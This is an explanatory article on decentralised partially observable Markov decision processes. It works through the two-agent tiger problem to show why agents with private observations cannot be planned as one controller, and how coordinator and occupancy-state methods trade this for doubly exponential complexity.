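# Dec-POMDPs and multi-agent coexistence: why separate learners cannot be treated as one cooperative controller

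## What a Dec-POMDP describes

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is a mathematical model of several agents that act in one environment and receive a common reward, while each agent chooses its actions from its own observations alone. An agent can be anything that takes in observations and picks actions, such as a robot, a network router or a piece of software. Researchers in artificial intelligence and control engineering have applied the model to Mars rovers, sensor networks, rescue teams and queues that pass jobs to one another. Treating the agents as a single decision-maker is sometimes sound, but often it is not.

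### From one agent to several

The simplest relative of the Dec-POMDP is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has only one agent. At each time step, the agent sees the state of the environment, picks an action and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. This condition, the Markov property, means that given the current state, earlier states and actions do not help predict the future. The agent therefore needs no memory and can choose its action from the current state alone.

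In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent does not see the state. A standard example is the tiger problem, introduced by Leslie Kaelbling and colleagues in 1998. A person stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. Each door is equally likely to hide the tiger. At each step the person may open the left door, open the right door or listen, which carries a small penalty and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, the probability that the tiger is there is 85%, and a second growl from the left raises it to about 97%. An agent's belief is this kind of probability distribution over what it cannot see, computed from what it has observed. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) explains that a single agent can act on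 its belief and forget the observations behind it without any loss.

A version of the problem from 2003 adds a second person to the hallway. *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) uses it as one of its standard examples. The two people listen independently. They cannot see each other's actions or tell each other what they heard, and both share the outcome when either opens a door. The penalty for opening the tiger's door is smaller if they open it together, and the reward for opening the treasure's door together is larger. So each has good reason to care what the other is about to do but cannot find out directly.

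### The parts of the model

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, gave problems of this sort their name and their formal definition. Notation has shifted a little since. In the form that Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues, in *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use, a Dec-POMDP is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, h⟩ together with an initial distribution b₀:

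- I is the finite set of agents, numbered 1 to n.
- S is the set of states the environment can be in, and b₀ gives the probability of each state at the start.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from every agent makes up a joint action a = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩.
- T, the transition function, gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that joint action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R, the reward function, attaches a single number R(s, a) to each state and joint action. It is the whole team's reward.
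- Ωᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive. One observation for every agent makes up a joint observation o = ⟨o₁, …, oₙ⟩.
- O, the observation function, gives the probability P(o | a, s′) of joint observation o when joint action a has led to state s′. Agent i receives only its own component, oᵢ.
- h, the horizon, is the number of steps until the process ends.

Problems with no fixed end use a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, instead of a finite horizon. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, which keeps the total finite. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Decentralized Training and Execution in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, includes both the horizon and the discount in the tuple but notes that a problem typically needs only one of them.

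Suppose that in the first time step of the tiger problem, the tiger is behind the left door and both agents listen. The reward function gives the team a negative reward for listening. The transition function leaves the tiger where it is, since nobody has opened a door. The observation function then draws a sound for each agent. Both hear the tiger on the left with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and both hear it on the right with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. In the remaining 25.5% of cases, one hears left and the other hears right. Each agent records only its own action and sound, so in those cases they enter the second step with opposite evidence and neither knows it.

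If one agent had opened a door, the environment would have placed the tiger and the treasure afresh, again with even odds. In the standard version, neither agent notices the attack or the penalty, and the episode continues. Oliehoek and colleagues concede that a more natural version might end the episode at that point. The agents notice nothing because the definition requires all information that reaches an agent, including anything a reward could reveal about the state, to come through its observations. A designer who wants the agents to notice the attack has to include it in the observation sets Ωᵢ and the observation function O.

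### Histories, policies and their value

An agent's history is the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received. Its policy πᵢ is a rule that leads from any such history hᵢ to its next action, and a joint policy π = ⟨π₁, …, πₙ⟩ contains one rule for every agent. Policies may involve chance, in which case the probability of a joint action factors into separate pieces:

π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

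where h collects all the agents' histories. This product is what decentralisation amounts to in symbols. A single controller, meaning one decision-maker that receives every agent's observations and chooses every agent's action, could use any rule at all from h to a. The agents of a Dec-POMDP are confined to rules that split into factors, each with one agent's history as its only input.

Every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has at least one optimal joint policy that is deterministic, so agents don't need to randomize. A deterministic policy needs only the agent's observations as input, because the agent can work out its past actions from those observations and the policy itself. The number of policies still grows quickly with the number of steps. With the tiger problem's three actions and two sounds, a policy for three steps has to name an action for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different sequences of sounds.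 That makes 3⁷ = 2,187 policies for each agent and almost 4.8 million joint policies. Letting agents react only to their latest observation reduces the number, and Amato notes that some researchers define policies this way. Such policies can be arbitrarily worse than ones that use the history. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) compromises by giving each agent a fixed memory, in the form of a small number of internal states that the agent updates, and accepts that the best policy of this kind may fall short of the best one overall.

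The value of a joint policy is its expected return, the average total reward over everything that chance may do:

V(π) = E[ R(s⁰, a⁰) + γR(s¹, a¹) + γ²R(s², a²) + … ]

with γ = 1 when the horizon is finite. To solve a Dec-POMDP is to find a joint policy for which this number is as high as possible.

*Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control* (Mahajan, Martins and colleagues, 2012) gives an example small enough to work by hand. It lasts one step and uses costs instead of rewards, so lower is better. Agent 1 chooses U or D and learns only whether the state is s₁. Agent 2 chooses L or R and learns only whether the state is s₃.

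| State | Probability | Cost of U, L | Cost of U, R | Cost of D, L | Cost of D, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| s₂ | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| s₃ | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Each agent has four policies, so there are sixteen joint policies. In the best joint policy, agent 1 plays U in s₁ and D otherwise, while agent 2 plays L in s₃ and R otherwise. The expected cost is 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. A single controller with both observations would know the state exactly, but it could not lower the expected cost, because the two agents already choose the lowest-cost pair of actions in every state.

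That result depends on the particular costs, though. If we swap the 3 and the 1 in the row for s₂, a single controller still gets an expected cost of 0.3 by choosing U and R in s₂ and D and L in s₃. But agent 1 cannot tell s₂ from s₃, so it cannot play U in one and D in the other. The best the two agents can do is have agent 1 always play U, for an expected cost of 0.7. Their observations are the same as before, but they do worse than the single controller because, under the new costs, agent 1's best action depends on a difference that only agent 2 can see.

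### Planning, learning and execution

The tuple contains no policies and doesn't specify who works them out. Amato and colleagues point out that a Dec-POMDP assumes only that the agents can carry out a solution separately, however that solution is produced.

Planning starts from a known model. A planner who knows the whole tuple computes a joint policy and gives each agent its part. In the setting of Oliehoek and colleagues, this happens centrally and in advance, and afterwards each agent knows only the joint policy and its own history.

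Agents start learning without the model (T, O and R), so they have to find good policies by acting and seeing what happens. The rule that agents don't observe rewards has to be relaxed here, since an agent that never received a reward would have nothing to learn from. Amato therefore assumes that a separate learner sees its own action, its own observation and the common reward at every step, but never the other agents' actions or observations.

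In a Dec-POMDP, execution (the use of finished policies) is always decentralised, but learning can be centralised. In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), the agents learn with access to everybody's information and then act on private histories. If the agents could not coordinate beforehand and must learn while they act, both learning and execution have to be decentralised. An engineer who trains a fleet of robots in a simulator can choose between these arrangements, but the owner of one robot among strangers' robots cannot.

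### Neighbouring models

Two questions are enough to place the Dec-POMDP among its relatives: who sees what, and whose reward counts.

| Model | Who sees what | Whose reward counts |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent MDP (MMDP) | Every agent sees the state | One reward for all |
| POMDP | A single agent has partial observations | That agent's |
| Dec-MDP | Each agent has its own observations, which together determine the state | One reward for all |
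| Dec-POMDP | Each agent has its own observations, which even together may leave the state uncertain | One reward for all |
| Partially observable stochastic game (POSG) | As in a Dec-POMDP | Each agent has its own reward |

The five models are nested, with the POSG the most general. Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein's *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* treats a shared payoff as a special case of the POSG. A Dec-POMDP with one agent is a POMDP, and one whose joint observation always determines the state is a Dec-MDP.

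The multi-agent MDP comes closest to a single controller because every agent observes the full state. But if two joint actions are equally good, the agents may choose their parts from different ones, and the resulting combination can be bad. The agents therefore need a shared way to break ties.

The Dec-MDP is harder than it looks, as Bernstein and colleagues show with a simple construction. To any Dec-POMDP with two agents, they add a third that sees the state perfectly but has only one action, which affects nothing. The joint observation now determines the state, so the result is a Dec-MDP, but the first two agents are no better off because the third cannot tell them what it sees.

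Agents could share information by message, which the model allows. Seuken and Zilberstein show how to build messages from the model's ordinary parts. Steps for acting alternate with steps for communicating, and a message is an action that may carry a penalty and that the other agents receive as an observation. If messages carry no penalty, arrive instantly and are never lost, the agents can share all their observations at every step, and the problem becomes a POMDP with a single controller. Penalties, delays and losses keep it decentralised. A planner who writes all the policies also decides what the messages mean, but agents built by separate developers may have no such agreement.

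### Where the idea came from

Economists studied this problem first, in the theory of teams, which goes back to Radner and Marschak's discussion paper *Team Decision Problems* (1955, published in 1962) and their 1972 book. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, describes a team as decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different variables and may act on different information. Radner places team theory between the theory of individual decisions under uncertainty and the theory of games. The Dec-POMDP keeps both shared elements, with R as the common interest and b₀ as the common starting belief.

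The early team problems were static, meaning that no member's action changed what another member would observe. Hans Witsenhausen, a control theorist, studied systems in which one controller's action can alter what another sees later. A controller may then have reason to act in order to inform another, which control theorists call signalling. Witsenhausen showed how much this matters in an example published in 1968. When one controller with a full memory runs a system with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the best rule is linear. Witsenhausen kept the same kind of dynamics, noise and costs but split the task between two controllers, the second of which does not learn what the first one saw or did. Some non-linear rules then beat every linear one. Gupta and Murray, in *Lecture Summary*, observe that the problem becomes an ordinary one if the second controller has access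 to either the first one's measurement or its action.

The idea of an information structure comes from this work. *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2014) describes it as who knows what about the system and when. Witsenhausen called the structure classical if each decision-maker knows everything that those who acted earlier knew. A team with a classical structure is equivalent to a single controller if its members also pursue one objective under one agreed plan. Dec-POMDPs in general have non-classical structures, and Sinha and colleagues give this as the reason that standard dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind most single-agent planning, does not carry over to them.

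Bernstein and colleagues expressed these ideas in terms of Markov decision processes. They cite work from the same year by Leonid Peshkin and colleagues that uses essentially the same model under another name. Bernstein's group added a measure of how much harder such problems are to solve than those of a single controller, and found that the difference is large.

### Non-cooperative agents and coexistence

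Researchers usually call the agents in a Dec-POMDP cooperative because they share a reward. The term "non-cooperative" is more ambiguous, since it can describe at least three situations.

Agents that share a goal may still have no means of coordinating. For example, two rescue robots from different manufacturers may be looking for the same survivors without a common radio or any agreement on who searches where, so they get in each other's way.

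"Non-cooperative" can also mean that agents have different rewards, which is how Seuken and Zilberstein use the term for POSGs. Different rewards may overlap a good deal. For example, two drivers at a junction each want to go first, but both want to avoid a crash.

Different rewards can also mean opposition, as in two-player poker, where whatever one player wins the other loses. Writers can easily mistake different rewards for opposition. For example, *Multiagent Teams* (Mahajan, 2024) contrasts teams with games in which each agent has its own objective and the agents "compete". That description fits the poker players better than the drivers.

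A Dec-POMDP has a common reward by definition, so it can represent the rescue robots but not the drivers or the poker players. Much of the planning literature also assumes that the team agreed on its joint policy in advance, and *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan, 2014) lists the enforceability of all prior agreements among the simplifications of team problems. If the robots' makers have never spoken, there is no agreement to enforce. The tuple may still describe the robots' situation well, but a joint policy computed from it is useless to them unless someone can install it in both machines.

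Coexistence is the wider condition in which several agents use one environment without a shared controller, and often without a shared designer or a communication channel. Their rewards may be the same or different. Three things separate these agents from one another and from a single controller, and each appears in a different part of the formalism.

Agents can be separate in their information, their learning or their objectives, and any of these separations can occur without the others. Every true Dec-POMDP has separate information, described by Ωᵢ and O, because each agent acts on a history that the others do not have. The tuple does not describe learning. Agents may get their policies from one planner or one training run, or each may learn alone while the others are changing too. Separate objectives require replacing the tuple's single R with an Rᵢ for each agent. Two copies of one program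 on two robots may differ only in what their cameras show them, whereas rival companies' radio networks in the same band can be separate in all three ways.

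## Why private observations cannot be merged into one belief

Having separate information is enough to prevent agents from handling a hidden state in the usual way, which is to replace an agent's history with a belief. Even if two agents share a reward, remember everything and know each other's policies, they may still be unable to form the belief that a single controller would act on.

### How one agent turns its history into a belief

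Suppose an agent in a POMDP has belief b, takes action a and then receives observation o. Its new belief in each state s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | a, s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum applies the transition function to the old belief to predict the environment's current state. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely that state was to produce o. Dividing by the overall probability of o makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

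In the one-person tiger problem, this formula gives the figures of 85% and 97% for one and two growls from the left. For the first growl, the calculation is

0.85 × 0.5 ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

A growl from the right would then bring the belief back to 0.5. So a person who has heard growls from the left, right, left and right is in the same position as one who has just arrived, which is why the belief can replace the whole history.

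### What a joint belief requires

A single controller that runs both agents in the two-person version can do the same. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) gives the controller's update as the formula above, except that a is now the joint action and o the joint observation. The result is the joint belief. If each agent hears one growl from the left, the joint belief is 97% for the left door, just as if one person had heard two. If the agents hear growls from opposite sides, it is 50% for each door.

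Neither agent can do this calculation while acting because, as Oliehoek and colleagues point out, it requires the whole team's actions and observations, and each agent has only its own. If agent 1 knows the joint policy, it knows what agent 2 would do after any sequence of sounds, but not which sequence agent 2 has heard.

Each agent can still work out a private belief about the tiger. But when the two hear it on opposite sides, one is 85% confident that the tiger is on the left and the other is 85% confident that it is on the right. Their observations together give a 50% chance for each side, but neither agent can work this out because it doesn't know what the other heard.

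### The tiger problem over two steps

Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, published the two-agent rules in 2003. The team receives these rewards:

| Joint action | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both open the right door | +20 | −50 |
| Both open the left door | −50 | +20 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −100 |
| One opens the right door, the other listens | +9 | −101 |
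| One opens the left door, the other listens | −101 | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |

Sounds carry information only if both agents listen. If either opens a door, each agent hears left or right with even odds.

With two steps to play, both agents should listen first. If they open a door without listening, their average reward is −15 even if they pick the same door, and they learn nothing. Listening gives a reward of −2, and the agents must then decide what to do in the second step.

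A single controller looks at both sounds. They agree with probability 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745, and the controller then has both agents open the other door. If the sounds disagree, it is back at even odds and has both listen again. The second step is worth

0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 2 = 12.8

and the total is 12.8 − 2 = +10.8.

Now suppose the agents cannot share, and each simply opens the door opposite the growl it heard. Each is right 85% of the time, but the second step is worth

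0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 = −12.2

for a total of −14.2. Only the last term has changed. In the 25.5% of cases where the sounds disagree, the controller sees the disagreement and pays 2, whereas the separate agents open different doors and pay 100. That accounts for the entire difference of 25 points between the two totals.

More cautious plans also do worse than listening again. If one agent acts on what it heard while the other listens, the second step is worth 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5. The agents could also avoid opening different doors by agreeing that each will open only the right-hand door, and only after hearing a growl from the left. This averages −5.8, because one of them often opens the tiger's door alone. Listening again is the best second step, so the best total without sharing is −4, and the agents ignore evidence that would be useful if pooled.

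### What an agent has to track instead

To choose well, an agent must therefore consider what the others are about to do. Each agent could keep a model of the others, an approach that Oliehoek and colleagues mention and set aside. But because the others are modelling it too, each agent would need beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on without end.

Nair and colleagues avoid the regress by holding the other agents' policies fixed. Agent 1 then faces an ordinary POMDP, although a larger one. Its hidden state is the pair (s, h₂), made up of the state of the environment and agent 2's history. One step goes as follows:

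1. Agent 1 picks a₁. Agent 2 does whatever its policy prescribes for its history, so the joint action is a = ⟨a₁, π₂(h₂)⟩.
2. The team receives R(s, a), and the environment moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a).
3. The observations o₁ and o₂ arrive with probability P(o₁, o₂ | a, s′). Agent 1 sees o₁, and agent 2's history grows from h₂ to h₂o₂.

All of these probabilities depend only on the current pair and on a₁, so the pair has the Markov property and the usual belief update works:

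b₁′(s′, h₂o₂) = P(o₁, o₂ | a, s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b₁(s, h₂) ÷ P(o₁ | b₁, a₁)

This formula has the same form as the single-agent one, but agent 1 never sees o₂, so it has to keep a separate probability for each value o₂ might have had. Researchers use the term "multi-agent belief" for this kind of joint distribution over the state and what the other agents have seen or will do.

Take agent 1 after one joint listen in which it heard the tiger on the left, and suppose that agent 2's fixed policy is to open the door opposite its own growl. Agent 1's multi-agent belief has four entries:

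| Tiger | Agent 2 heard | Probability | Agent 2 opens | Reward if agent 1 opens right | Reward if agent 1 listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7225 | Right | +20 | +9 |
| Left | Right | 0.1275 | Left | −100 | −101 |
| Right | Left | 0.0225 | Right | −50 | −101 |
| Right | Right | 0.1275 | Left | −100 | +9 |

Opening the right-hand door gives an average reward of −12.2 and listening gives −7.5, so agent 1 should listen. Its best action can change with a different partner. If agent 2 always opened the right-hand door, whatever it heard, opening that door too would average 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = +9.5. If agent 2 always listened, opening the right-hand door would average −7.5 and listening would give −2, so agent 1 should listen. Agent 1 is 85% confident that the tiger is on the left in all three cases, so its belief about the state alone does not determine its best action.

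An agent's best response is the policy that does best against the other agents' given policies, and a joint policy is an equilibrium if every agent is playing a best response. Listening twice is both an equilibrium and the best joint policy here, but an equilibrium can be worse than the best joint policy. Nair and colleagues tried a variant in which the team loses nothing, instead of 50, if both agents open the right-hand door and find the tiger. Opening that door together at every step then earns 20 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages +20 over two steps. But if one agent always listens, the other still does best to listen too, so the pair can get stuck at −4. When Nair and colleagues improved one agent's policy at a time while holding the other's fixed, the search sometimes ended at a joint policy worse than the best one. Restarting from new random points let the search escape.

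The multi-agent belief also simplifies the problem much less than an ordinary belief does. After t joint listens, it covers 2 × 2ᵗ combinations of the tiger's position and the other agent's observation history, or four after one listen and 128 after six. Nair and colleagues' program for computing best responses this way took 1.4 seconds on the six-step problem and 30 seconds on the seven-step one. The method also requires π₂ to be known and fixed. Amato notes that if the other agents are learning, the POMDP keeps changing.

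### Coordinating without sharing anything

With more time, the agents can do better than −4. Oliehoek and colleagues computed optimal values of 5.19 for three steps and 4.80 for four. The agents achieve both values with a simple rule. Each agent listens until the last step, then opens a door only if every growl it heard came from the other side, and otherwise listens once more. The table shows what happens in the last step. With only one listen before the last step, this rule is the plan that failed in the two-step problem.

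| Outcome of the last step | Reward | After one listen | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure's door | +20 | 72.3% | 52.2% | 37.7% |
| One opens the treasure's door, the other listens | +9 | 0 | 36.8% | 47.0% |
| Both listen | −2 | 0 | 6.5% | 14.6% |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| They open different doors | −100 | 25.5% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
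| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 | 0 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| **Average reward of the last step** | | −12.2 | +9.2 | +10.8 |
| **Total, with earlier listening** | | −14.2 | +5.19 | +4.80 |

Two growls from the same side are good evidence of where the tiger is, and also evidence of what the other agent heard. After one growl from the left, there is a 25.5% chance that the other agent heard one from the right. After two from the left, the chance that the other agent heard two from the right is only 4.4%. An agent with mixed evidence listens, so the team often earns 9 instead of 20 but rarely loses 100.

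The agents exchange nothing during this. They agreed beforehand on the rule and the step at which it applies, and they rely on that agreement. If agent 2 opened a door after the first growl, agent 1 would gain much less by waiting.

The four-step problem has a slightly lower value than the three-step one because the extra listen subtracts 2 from the total reward and improves the last step by only 1.6. The total also depends on when the agents open a door. Oliehoek and colleagues tried a planning method that estimates future rewards as if the agents will see the state from the next step on, which leaves little reason to listen again before opening. In the four-step problem, this method had the agents open after two matching growls and then listen, for a total of 3.19.

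### How large the gap becomes

Al-Husseini and colleagues computed optimal values for longer versions of the problem. They compared three cases: the agents never share information, a controller pools all of it, or, in between, agents that listen together sometimes get to exchange their histories.

| Steps | No sharing | Occasional sharing | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.2 | 27.2 | 47.7 |
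| 9 | 15.6 | 30.9 | 53.5 |
| 10 | 15.2 | 34.7 | 60.5 |

Their appendix gives the accuracy of listening as 75%, but the column without sharing is consistent with the standard 85%. The nine-step value is exactly three times the optimal three-step value, and the ten-step value equals the combined value of two three-step plans and one four-step plan. Chaining short plans also explains how the agents keep going when neither can tell whether the other has opened a door. They count steps, and at an agreed step both discard what they have heard and start listening again.

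Sharing observations late is better than not sharing them. In the three-step problem, suppose each agent learns the other's sounds one step after they occur. Before the last step, both then know whether their first growls agreed, and can act on that as the two-step controller did. The value is 12.8 − 4 = 8.8, compared with 5.2 for no sharing and about 13.0 for immediate pooling. Oliehoek and colleagues proved that, in general, shortening the delay never lowers the optimal value.

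### Better sensors and more memory

A natural objection is that all this comes from poor hearing, and that an engineer should simply fit better microphones. Better hearing does help. These are the optimal totals for the two-step problem at different accuracies:

| Accuracy of each agent | No sharing | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | −4.0 | +10.8 |
| 95% | +6.4 | +15.7 |
| 99% | +15.6 | +17.6 |
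| 100% | +18.0 | +18.0 |

At 95% hearing accuracy and above, each agent does best by acting on the growl it hears. The gap closes completely only at 100%, when each agent's own observation identifies the state and the problem becomes a multi-agent MDP. At 99%, the agents still hear the growl from opposite sides about 2% of the time, and they lose nearly two points because the penalty for opening different doors is so large.

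Noise is only part of the explanation. Suppose both agents listen through one shared microphone that is right 85% of the time. They have less information in total, because they get one sound instead of two. But they always hear the same thing, so they can always open the same door, and the two steps are worth 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 − 2 = +7.5. With two separate microphones of the same quality, the best they can do is −4, because they lose more by not knowing what the other heard than they gain from the second sound. An engineer who can't make sensors perfect may therefore do better to give all agents the same readings.

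More memory cannot raise the optimal values above, because they already assume that each agent remembers everything it has done and heard. The information each agent lacks is in the other agent's history. More memory helps only agents that remember too little, such as one that remembers only its latest growl and so cannot follow the rule that earns 5.19.

*Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) reports tiger experiments in which each agent has only a few internal states. Adding a correlation device, a random signal that both agents see and that carries no information about the tiger, greatly increased the value of the best policies found. The signal lets these agents vary their behaviour together despite their limited memory. If the agents have full memory and the horizon is fixed, the signal adds no value, because it can only make them switch between joint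 policies, and the average value of several joint policies is never higher than the value of the best one.

How much value agents lose by keeping observations private also depends on the task. Mismatched actions carry a severe penalty in the tiger problem, but not in many others. Al-Husseini and colleagues ran the same comparison on a problem in which two firefighters choose among three burning houses, and each sees flames only at their own location, and unreliably. Over three steps, the optimal value was −5.74 without sharing and −5.72 with full sharing. In a task where two robots push boxes, it was 66.1 without sharing and 66.8 with it. A firefighter can usually do something useful without knowing what the other has seen, but an agent about to open a door in the tiger problem badly needs to know what the other heard.

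## Planning a team as one controller, and what it costs

The agents in the tiger problem cannot form a joint belief while they act, but a planner who knows the model can decide beforehand what each agent will do after every sequence of sounds it might hear. The planner is then a single decision-maker, and the best solution to the planner's problem is also the best joint policy for the team. This equivalence is exact, and it is the strongest argument for treating a team as one controller. But the planner's problem is far larger than the one a single controller would face, and the argument only covers agents that carry out the planner's choices.

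### Choosing rules instead of actions

Whether an agent should open the right-hand door depends on what it will hear, so a planner cannot sensibly fix that action in advance. The planner can instead choose a prescription, which is a function that assigns an action to each private history the agent might have. In the second step of the tiger problem, one prescription is "open the door opposite the growl" and another is "listen, whatever you heard". The agent applies the function to its own history, so the planner never needs to know what the agent heard.

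Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) introduce the idea with a one-step example in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. Two agents see a common signal, which is 0 or 1, and each also sees a private signal of 0 or 1. Each agent then picks one of two actions. A policy names an action for each of the four combinations of common and private signals, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 policies and the pair has 16² = 256 joint policies.

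Now imagine a coordinator who sees only the common signal and responds by giving each agent a prescription for its private signal. Each agent has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs. The expected cost splits into two parts:

J = P(0) × E[cost | common signal 0] + P(1) × E[cost | common signal 1]

The pair of prescriptions for signal 0 affects only the first part, and the pair for signal 1 affects only the second, so the coordinator can search for each pair separately. This finds the same optimum with 16 + 16 = 32 evaluations instead of 256.

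### A coordinator that sees only common information

Nayyar and colleagues extend this to problems with many steps by splitting what each agent knows into common and private information. The common information c is stored in a shared memory that every agent can read and from which nothing is ever deleted. Agent i's private information pᵢ is its latest observation and anything else from its own past that it keeps private. After each step, the agents follow an agreed protocol for what to add to the shared memory.

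The coordinator sees c and nothing else. One step goes as follows:

1. The coordinator has a belief Π(s, p₁, …, pₙ), which gives the probability of each state and each combination of private information, given c.
2. It chooses a prescription γᵢ for every agent.
3. Each agent applies its prescription to its private information, so aᵢ = γᵢ(pᵢ). The team receives R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state.
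4. The agents add new data z to the shared memory, and the coordinator updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

This is an ordinary POMDP with one decision-maker. Its hidden state is (s, p₁, …, pₙ), its action is the set of prescriptions γ, and its observation is z. Written for rewards, the coordinator's dynamic program is

V_t(Π) = max over γ of E[ R(s, γ(p)) + V_{t+1}(Π′) | Π, γ ]

where Π′ is the updated belief. The coordinator starts with the last step, finds the best prescriptions for each belief it might hold then, and works backwards. Standard dynamic programming needs a decision-maker who remembers everything that earlier decisions relied on. No agent in the team fits that description, because each one lacks the others' histories. The coordinator does fit it, because its decisions rely only on the shared memory.

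The agents can act without an actual coordinator. Each agent can read c and knows the plan, so it can work out which prescriptions the coordinator would have chosen, now and at every earlier step. Nayyar and colleagues prove that each joint policy corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

The three-step tiger problem with delayed sharing illustrates the method. Suppose both agents listen twice and each learns the other's sound one step late. Before the last step, the shared memory contains both sounds from the first listen, but each agent's second sound is still private.

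| First sounds | Coordinator's belief that the tiger is on the left | Best prescriptions | Average reward of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both left | 97% | Both open the right door, whatever they heard second | +17.9 |
| One left, one right | 50% | Both listen, whatever they heard second | −2 |
| Both right | 3% | Both open the left door, whatever they heard second | +17.9 |

These prescriptions do not depend on the private sound, and they give the total of 8.8 already reported for a one-step delay. If both agents first heard a growl from the left and each opened the right-hand door only after hearing a second growl from the left, the last step would average 15.3, because one agent would often not open it even though the evidence was already good.

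The coordinator also updates its belief using what the agents' actions reveal. Suppose the agents can see each other's actions but cannot share what they hear. After one joint listen, the coordinator prescribes that each agent open the right-hand door if it heard a growl from the left, and otherwise listen again. If both agents then listen, everyone can infer that both heard a growl from the right. The coordinator rules out the private histories that would have led to other actions, and its belief that the tiger is on the right rises from 50% to 97% before it considers any new sounds. Witsenhausen studied this kind of signalling, and the coordinator's dynamic program automatically weighs its benefits against any reward lost by signalling.

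### When the agents share nothing

If the agents never share anything, the coordinator never receives an observation, and its belief covers the state and every agent's whole history. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, call this distribution the occupancy state. Let η(s, h) be the probability that the environment is in state s and the agents have joint history h, and let δ be the joint prescription, meaning one prescription for every agent. The update is

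η′(s′, ho) = P(o | a, s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) η(s, h), where a = δ(h)

and ho is the history h extended by the joint observation o. The formula looks like the single-agent belief update without the division at the end. A single agent divides by the probability of what it has just observed, but the planner observes nothing and keeps every possibility in the table.

In the tiger problem, the occupancy state after one joint listen has eight entries:

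| Tiger | Both heard left | Agent 1 left, agent 2 right | Agent 1 right, agent 2 left | Both heard right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.36125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.01125 |
| Right | 0.01125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.36125 |

The planner can compare rules from the frequencies alone, without identifying which entry will turn out to be true. The expected reward of a joint prescription is the sum of η(s, h) × R(s, δ(h)) over all entries. This again gives −12.2 for "open the door opposite the growl" and −2 for "listen", so the planner can choose between them without computing a belief about what any agent heard.

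The next occupancy state depends only on the current one and on δ, so the process has the Markov property. It also involves no chance, because the random events of the original problem are already inside the distribution. The dynamic program is therefore simple to write:

V_t(η) = max over δ of [ Σ η(s, h) R(s, δ(h)) + V_{t+1}(η′) ]

with a value of zero after the last step. Its solution is a sequence of joint prescriptions that the planner can fix before the first step. In the common-information version, the plan can branch on what the agents share.

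Dibangoye and colleagues also show that the value function is piecewise linear and convex. Each way of completing the plan has an expected return that is a weighted sum of the entries of η, and so is linear in η. The optimal value at any η is the highest of these linear functions. POMDPs have value functions of the same shape. Many POMDP solvers rely on this shape because a plan computed for one belief gives a lower bound on the value at every other belief. Those solvers can now plan for teams as well.

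### The price in the tiger problem

At every step, the dynamic program has to find the best joint prescription, and the number of these grows very quickly.

| Step | Sound sequences an agent may have heard | Prescriptions per agent | Joint prescriptions | Joint actions for a single controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 81 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 81 | 6,561 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 6,561 | 43,046,721 | 9 |
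| 5 | 16 | 43,046,721 | about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 9 |

A single controller that has pooled the agents' sounds picks one of nine joint actions at every step. The planner has to decide what each agent would do after every sequence of sounds, including those that will never occur. Multiplying the first four rows gives about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies for the four-step problem. In general, N agents with a actions and o observations each have a^(N(o^τ − 1)/(o − 1)) joint policies over τ steps, so the number of joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps.

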